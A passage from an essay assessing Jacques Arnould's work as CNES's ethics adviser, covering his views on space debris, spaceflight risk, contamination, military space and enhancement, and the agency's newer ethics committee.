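His other evidence on contamination needs correcting. He told the audience that the Apollo 15 astronauts had driven an electric jeep to a probe launched a few months before, which he said carried perfectly preserved bacteria. It was the Apollo 12 crew who visited a probe, and they walked to it. The probe was Surveyor 3, a lander that had been on the Moon for two and a half years. Researchers later suspected that the bacteria had got onto its camera after the return to Earth. In the same lecture, while discussing the history of the space shuttle, Arnould had warned his listeners that his information probably needed checking.

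### Waste in orbit

The lecture begins with the fashion designer Paco Rabanne, who had announced that the Russian space station Mir would fall on France during the solar eclipse of August 1999. Arnould's colleagues struggled to persuade journalists that this could not happen. The French astronaut Jean-Pierre Haigneré photographed the eclipse from aboard Mir. The station came down in the Pacific in March 2001, in a controlled descent that hurt nobody. Arnould told the story because he thinks space ethics depends on explaining things well to the public, and he discussed space debris just as calmly.

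The lecture, as printed in 2004, includes a CNES table of objects in orbit. It lists 10,000 pieces larger than 10 centimetres, any of which could destroy a satellite, and 200,000 between 1 and 10 centimetres, which could do very serious damage. Operators can steer around the large pieces and shield a spacecraft against those under a centimetre, but the table gives no solution for the ones in between. The National's *Could space junk keep us trapped on Earth?* (2025) gives newer figures of about 54,000 objects over 10 centimetres and 1.2 million between 1 and 10, citing an ESA report from April of that year. Both counts are at least five times higher than in the CNES table, though the comparison is rough because the older figure for large pieces covers only objects that trackers had catalogued individually.

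Arnould surprised his colleagues by telling them that it is normal to produce debris. Every living organism produces waste, as does human culture, and he sees nothing morally wrong in that. He argues that people have a duty to manage their waste, and in particular to ask how the things they make can enter natural cycles of cleaning. This argument is useful in practice because engineers who don't feel accused are more likely to discuss the problem. The space agencies had already adopted their own rules of good conduct. Arnould wanted international law to follow, though he found the work at the United Nations long and complicated.

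The comparison with living things is weaker than it looks. On Earth, other organisms break down most natural waste. In low orbits the thin upper atmosphere gradually drags debris down, but higher up a dead satellite can circle for centuries, and Arnould himself says that space has neither dustbins nor sweepers. He therefore advises producing less debris at each launch. This is sensible, but it means that operators have a duty to limit the debris they produce as well as to manage it. It also makes debris harder to call "normal", since an amount that is harmless from one operator may be harmful from hundreds.

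### A culture of risk

Arnould is much more critical of caution. In his 2007 proposals, he complained that risk in modern societies seemed to have become confined to dangerous activities that individuals choose for themselves, and he asked whether it was time to bring back a real culture of risk. He quoted President Kennedy's 1962 statement that Americans had chosen to go to the Moon because it was hard. But he did not admire feats for their own sake. He wrote that nobody had ever converted Neil Armstrong's feat, as a rugby team converts a try with a kick, because the giant leap for mankind had not followed Armstrong's small step.

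*Le Rire d'Icare* (Arnould, 2013), "The Laughter of Icarus", is a 128-page book on risk and spaceflight. It begins with the opening of *The Merchant of Venice*, where the merchant Antonio is sad but says that his goods are safe because he has spread them over several ships. Arnould wonders whether too much safety is what makes him sad. He calls himself an earthling who has never tested his own wings, but he has met people who have, and he noticed that they were not sad. The example is charming, but Shakespeare's plot does not support Arnould's reading, because Antonio is less safe than he believes. He later hears that his ships are lost, and he nearly dies because of a bond he signed for a friend.

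In the 2003 lecture Arnould asked how NASA managers could have authorised the launch of the shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in 1986 when several warning signs were red. He also asked why they disregarded the engineers who had studied the foam that struck the wing of *Columbia* in 2003. Seven astronauts died in each accident. Inquiries examined the technical causes, but NASA set up no ethics committee after either accident. Arnould thought it had become hard to accept the risks of the early days of spaceflight, especially with a space station already in use.

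Arnould had assumed that the Russians took more risks than the Americans, until astronauts told him otherwise. The Russians tried to leave the crew some chance of escape, however small, at every moment of a mission, while shuttle crews had none during part of the ascent.

Together, these passages suggest a better position than the slogan about a culture of risk. People may accept great danger for a purpose they share, provided they know what the danger is and those in charge have done what they can to reduce it. Kennedy's remark about difficulty justifies none of the decisions that killed the two crews. Arnould could have drawn this distinction from his own examples and his pun on *ressort*, but in 2007 he praised risk without saying who may impose it on whom.

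### Reviewers, and a harder case

Tony Milligan (2012), a philosopher who works on space ethics, reviewed *Icarus' Second Chance* in *Space Policy*, a journal read by people who advise governments and agencies. ROOM, a space magazine, favourably reviewed Arnould's later book *Impossible Horizon* (2017). The reviewer describes fifteen brief chapters in 82 pages, with questions such as "Space at all costs?" as titles. The book's main idea is that people need a horizon, something that hides what lies beyond it and so draws them on. The reviewer grants that some readers will find the book a distraction from rocketry and life support, but thinks Arnould asks what most space professionals are too busy to ask, and calls it thought-provoking and readable.

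ROOM also quotes him on exploration as an essential part of "the humanism of space that I champion with all my heart", and adds that few professionals or enthusiasts would disagree. ROOM meant this kindly, but an ethics that almost everyone in the space business can endorse is unlikely to stop them from doing anything they want to do. Arnould's own enthusiasm is qualified, however. In the 2011 book he saw nothing yet to confirm the Russian pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's prediction that humanity would leave its cradle, and in a congress paper of the same year, *Why wandering among the stars?*, he asked why anyone should invest in something so expensive and risky.

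Arnould chooses to work by asking questions. He told his audience in 2003 that he would give them neither final conclusions nor a code of ethics, and the publisher of his *Ethics Handbook for the Space Odyssey* (2020) advertises his "particular questioning style". Milligan has since proposed, though not with Arnould in mind, that space ethics should either be fit to shape policy directly in a liberal democracy or contribute usefully to the discussion that comes before policy. Arnould's books offer much less by the first standard than by the second, where they do well because he gets engineers to talk about motives and puts debris, ownership, crew safety and contamination on one agenda.

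Engineers can sterilise a lander but not astronauts, and Cockell treats some contamination of Mars as inevitable once people arrive. The two reasons for planetary protection then become harder to reconcile with each other and with the wish to explore. Scientists might accept limited contamination in return for what a crew could discover, but anyone who values Martian microbes for their own sake would have grounds to refuse. Arnould champions exploration and also wants to avoid destroying other forms of life, but the myth of Icarus and the three kinds of *ressort* give no way to rank these aims.

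The ranking of creatures that Arnould took from Thomas Aquinas in 1995 would have given him at least a starting point, but it was theological, and at CNES he argued as a humanist. An agency deciding whether to approve the landing would need another basis for its priorities.

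## What the ethics adviser does at CNES

Arnould has no power to approve or refuse such a landing. In his 2007 proposals, he wrote that the post seldom led him to make decisions or even suggest changes to how the agency was organised. His job is to think about what CNES does and to get others to do the same, mostly through talks, books, articles and conversations with colleagues.

He still held the post in 2026. CNES's *COSPAR 2026* (2026), the French report to that summer's assembly of the international Committee on Space Research (COSPAR), calls him "Ethics Senior Adviser". He signed his column in the spring and summer issue of the agency's magazine, CNESMAG (2026), with a humbler French title, *chargé de mission* for ethical questions, as he had his 2007 paper.

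### From one adviser to a committee

In his lecture in late 2003, Arnould called ethics at CNES rather modest. The agency has since expanded it, creating a compliance and ethics office in 2018 and adopting a charter of ethics and professional conduct in December 2021. Philippe Clerc, the compliance officer, handles the integrity of contracts, business dealings and research, while Arnould handles the questions that particular missions raise. Both now work in the General Inspectorate and Quality Department, whose head, Philippe Guay, is among the senior managers on CNES's *Organization chart*.

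In a joint interview for the COSPAR report, Clerc and Arnould named falsified and plagiarised research among the worst aspects of their field and said the uncontrolled development of artificial intelligence was increasing the risk. They did not elaborate, and the issue concerns Clerc's side of the work more than Arnould's.

CNES announced a Space Mission Ethics Committee in June 2023, so Arnould's remark that the agency had no ethics committee is out of date. European Spaceflight's *CNES Creates Space Mission Ethics Committee* (2023) reported that CNES meant to use it mainly for questions about private companies in space. The chairman was Édouard Geffray, then head of French school education. The other permanent members were Eric Dautriat, a former director of launchers at CNES, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, who chaired two other ethics committees, and Pierre-Henri Gouyon, a professor at the National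 Museum of Natural History. By 2026 CNES also listed Mona Caroline Chammas and Lesley-Jane Smith. CNES describes Arnould as leading its work on mission ethics but does not name him as a member of the committee.

The committee began work in 2024 and presented its first study, on the ethics of producing and using data from space, to the CNES board in July 2025. It recommended certifying where data come from and keeping archives accessible, and it wanted the data recognised as part of humanity's heritage. The study includes a diagram that follows the data from the first design of a satellite to the point where the data disappear, and shows the organisations involved at each stage. For the stage where people copy, rework and rebroadcast the data, the committee simply asks who is responsible. It has taken the question behind Arnould's pun on *ressort* further for this one subject than he did for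 spaceflight as a whole. Its next subject is mega-constellations, very large fleets of satellites, and it plans a seminar on them for 2027.

Arnould had also called himself the only one of his kind among space agencies. In 2026 he and Clerc claimed only that CNES was among the first agencies to treat ethics in a structured way. It is unclear whether another agency has created an equivalent post.

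Other people at CNES have also worked on ethics. CNES's *Rapport d'étude de l'atelier « Enjeux éthiques de l'Espace »* (2025) presents the work of a group that met between 2019 and 2021 as part of Space'ibles, the agency's foresight programme. The group included a surgeon, a student and people from Dassault Aviation, ArianeGroup and ESA. They treated the ethics of space as a practical question of how space activities can go on benefiting everyone, including people outside the space business. They thought most people could accept the philosopher Paul Ricœur's definition of ethics as aiming at the good life, with and for others, in just institutions, but they still found the notion hard to define precisely. The 112-page study is a collective work, so it is not a guide to Arnould's own opinions.

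### Awkward subjects and a magazine column

In *Quelle éthique pour l'espace*, Arnould discussed the subjects he thought space ethics should cover, including several that were awkward for a space agency. One was nuclear power. American campaigners had opposed the launch of the Cassini probe because it carried plutonium, and he found their reaction understandable, since a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite had once come down in northern Canada. Another was the use of animals. Two monkeys had flown on an automatic spacecraft a few years earlier, and one had died after returning.

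He also spoke up for the CNES office that investigates reports of unidentified objects in the sky. He said that a small percentage of cases remained unexplained, but that this did not show extraterrestrials were responsible, and that the public deserved an explanation where one existed. CNESMAG's winter issue, *Espace : science essentielle* (2026), puts the unresolved share at 3.2 per cent.

Arnould's one-page column for the magazine is called "Espace éthique" in French and "Ethics Corner" in English. His column in an issue on space transport, CNESMAG (2024), was titled "Such a magnificent voyage". He usually starts with a myth, a proverb or an old letter and works towards a question for his colleagues.

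In a column that CNES (2025) published in its summer issue, Arnould compares military and civil spaceflight to twins. People feel uneasy when they cannot tell twins apart, and look for a way to separate or rank them. He accepts that soldiers and scientists have different aims, methods and ethics. But both were there when spaceflight began, both collect data from orbit, and both, he argues, ultimately seek knowledge and mastery. He calls war perhaps the "original sin" of space, but thinks spaceflight would probably never have matured without it. Since nobody can now separate the military and civil sides, he thinks people should decide what they want to use the power of spaceflight for.

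This is frank for a magazine issue devoted largely to the agency's defence work. It also makes the choice look more general than it is. An agency cannot undo the military origins of rockets, but it can take part in one military programme and decline another, and the column gives no criterion for choosing between them. The French government has sought such advice elsewhere. The minister for the armed forces requested the Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on Ethics of Space Defence* (2022), and the committee's members met representatives of CNES while preparing it.

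In the winter 2026 column, "Cosmét(h)ique", Arnould asks why pollution in orbit upsets people. The Greeks called the sky *kosmos* because of its beauty. Modern astronomers found that it is made of the same matter as the Earth and obeys the same laws, and it became the "universe". Arnould suspects that the older idea of a beautiful sky has survived. People love the images from the Hubble and James Webb telescopes, which astronomers have touched up under the influence of nineteenth-century paintings of the American West. They are also shocked by debris from satellites they can seldom see. He wonders whether they really fear collisions or feel that humans should not dirty something so beautiful.

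In 2003 he tried to calm the debate on debris by calling waste normal. Here he takes the revulsion more seriously and looks for its source, which is a better way to start a conversation with the public. But the two explanations can both be right, and an operator has to prevent collisions either way. He ends by asking people to get to know the sky better so that they can manage its resources and dangers.

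The same issue quotes him on scientific error. In March 2014 an American team using the BICEP2 telescope announced that it had found traces of gravitational waves from the first moments of the universe. Scientists on the European Planck mission suspected that dust in our galaxy had produced at least part of the signal. The two teams worked together and concluded that nobody had yet observed the waves directly. Arnould regards this as a success for collective work, because he sees uncertainty as a stage in research, not a failure. He adds that CNES engineers work in a similar way, constantly reducing uncertainty while accepting that nothing in space is ever certain. In passages like this he explains the agency's work to the public and offers little criticism of it.

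The spring and summer 2026 column, "De l'art de naviguer" ("On the Art of Navigation"), comes closest to describing what Arnould thinks an ethics adviser is for. He compares a public institution to a ship on a long voyage. It needs a destination, and its statement of purpose should help people judge whether its projects are justified, as well as serving the communications department. Without one, the institution becomes a ghost ship. Law and philosophical values are the charts and lighthouses that show where it may go, though no ship ties up to a lighthouse. Ideologies and political projects are the currents and winds. Arnould says that opposing them is useless and ignoring them is worse, so the crew should face them and, if possible, benefit from them.

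Arnould's comparison is weakest in its advice about currents. Sailors can't change a current, but a public agency can tell a minister that a project is wrong. The lighthouses in his comparison are supposed to set limits, so he should have said what the agency should do when political pressure is pushing it past them.

### Altering people for space travel

Arnould has also followed the debate about changing astronauts' bodies to help them survive in space. Szocik (2020) edited *Human Enhancements for Space Missions*, a collection on the ethics and theology of mostly biological changes to astronauts. The book treats enhancement in space as a serious and necessary option, unlike enhancement on Earth. Arnould (2023) reviewed it in *Theology and Science*, and he has written a chapter on space, human enhancement and religion, "Promise of heaven". He has therefore pursued the subject partly as a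 theologian, outside the humanist approach he adopted at the agency.

Arnould's public work for CNES offers questions to ask about enhancement but no rule. His humanism could apply to a genetically altered crew as easily as to a telescope. His lecture is more useful here, because in it he asked what risks astronauts are made to run and what precautions their employers take. A change that protected a crew from radiation might bring medical risks, and the crew would still have the change after coming home. In a podcast for Le Journal de l'Aviation during the French astronaut Thomas Pesquet's Alpha mission, Arnould advised people not to move too fast and to take the time to "inhabit" space, but he was talking about commercial spaceflight, not enhancement.

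### Inside the agency

Arnould's main argument for working inside a space agency is that ethics ought to be part of a scientist's job. In "Space ethics: a work in progress", his essay in the COSPAR report, he contrasts this with ethics that scientists feel is imposed "from outside". His example is planetary protection, whose rules he says scientists adopted for strictly scientific reasons. When COSPAR held a workshop on the ethics of these rules at Princeton in June 2010, the participants struggled to discuss the value of exploration and its ultimate aims. In the essay, Arnould separates scientific from ethical reasons more clearly than he had when discussing the Galileo probe.

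Working inside CNES also helps Arnould get a hearing. In the 2003 lecture, he said his colleagues had asked why CNES, a supplier of technology, should worry about how people used it. He answered that satellite images once classified as defence secrets were now on the internet, and that judging the consequences for privacy required technical expertise, which a public agency has. His first notes at the agency had also discussed military uses, about which people in France and the rest of Europe had been very discreet. His readers were surprised but interested. An outside critic could have made both points more forcefully, but would probably not have reached the same readers.

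The drawback is that he works for the agency he is supposed to question. In the three columns from 2025 and 2026, he does not object to any particular CNES programme. He can ask what an institution is for, but the people who run it can welcome the question without changing what they do.

The CNES committee has more outside expertise than a single adviser, but it is less independent than the ethics committee at the CNRS. CNRS's *Responsible research* describes that committee as an independent body of 16 members from all disciplines, which can call its own meetings and issues public recommendations. The CNES committee advises the agency's chief executive, and advises the board or the government only if the chief executive decides it should. Its chairman, Geffray, became France's education minister in October 2025, and one of its members used to run launchers for CNES.

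There is no public evidence that Arnould's advice changed a decision. Neither his accounts of the post nor the COSPAR report names a mission that CNES altered, delayed or dropped because of him. The closest case is the committee's study of space data, which covered a subject he had raised more than twenty years earlier, but CNES does not credit him with the idea. Advice given in conversation leaves few traces, so he may have had more influence than the record shows. The available evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the post is useful.

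Outsiders can check whether CNES has acted on at least one of Arnould's requests. He ended the navigation column by asking what citizens think of the services and defence CNES provides for them. In the COSPAR essay he admits that the agency has not yet broadly surveyed people's views on space, and says it must do so without delay.
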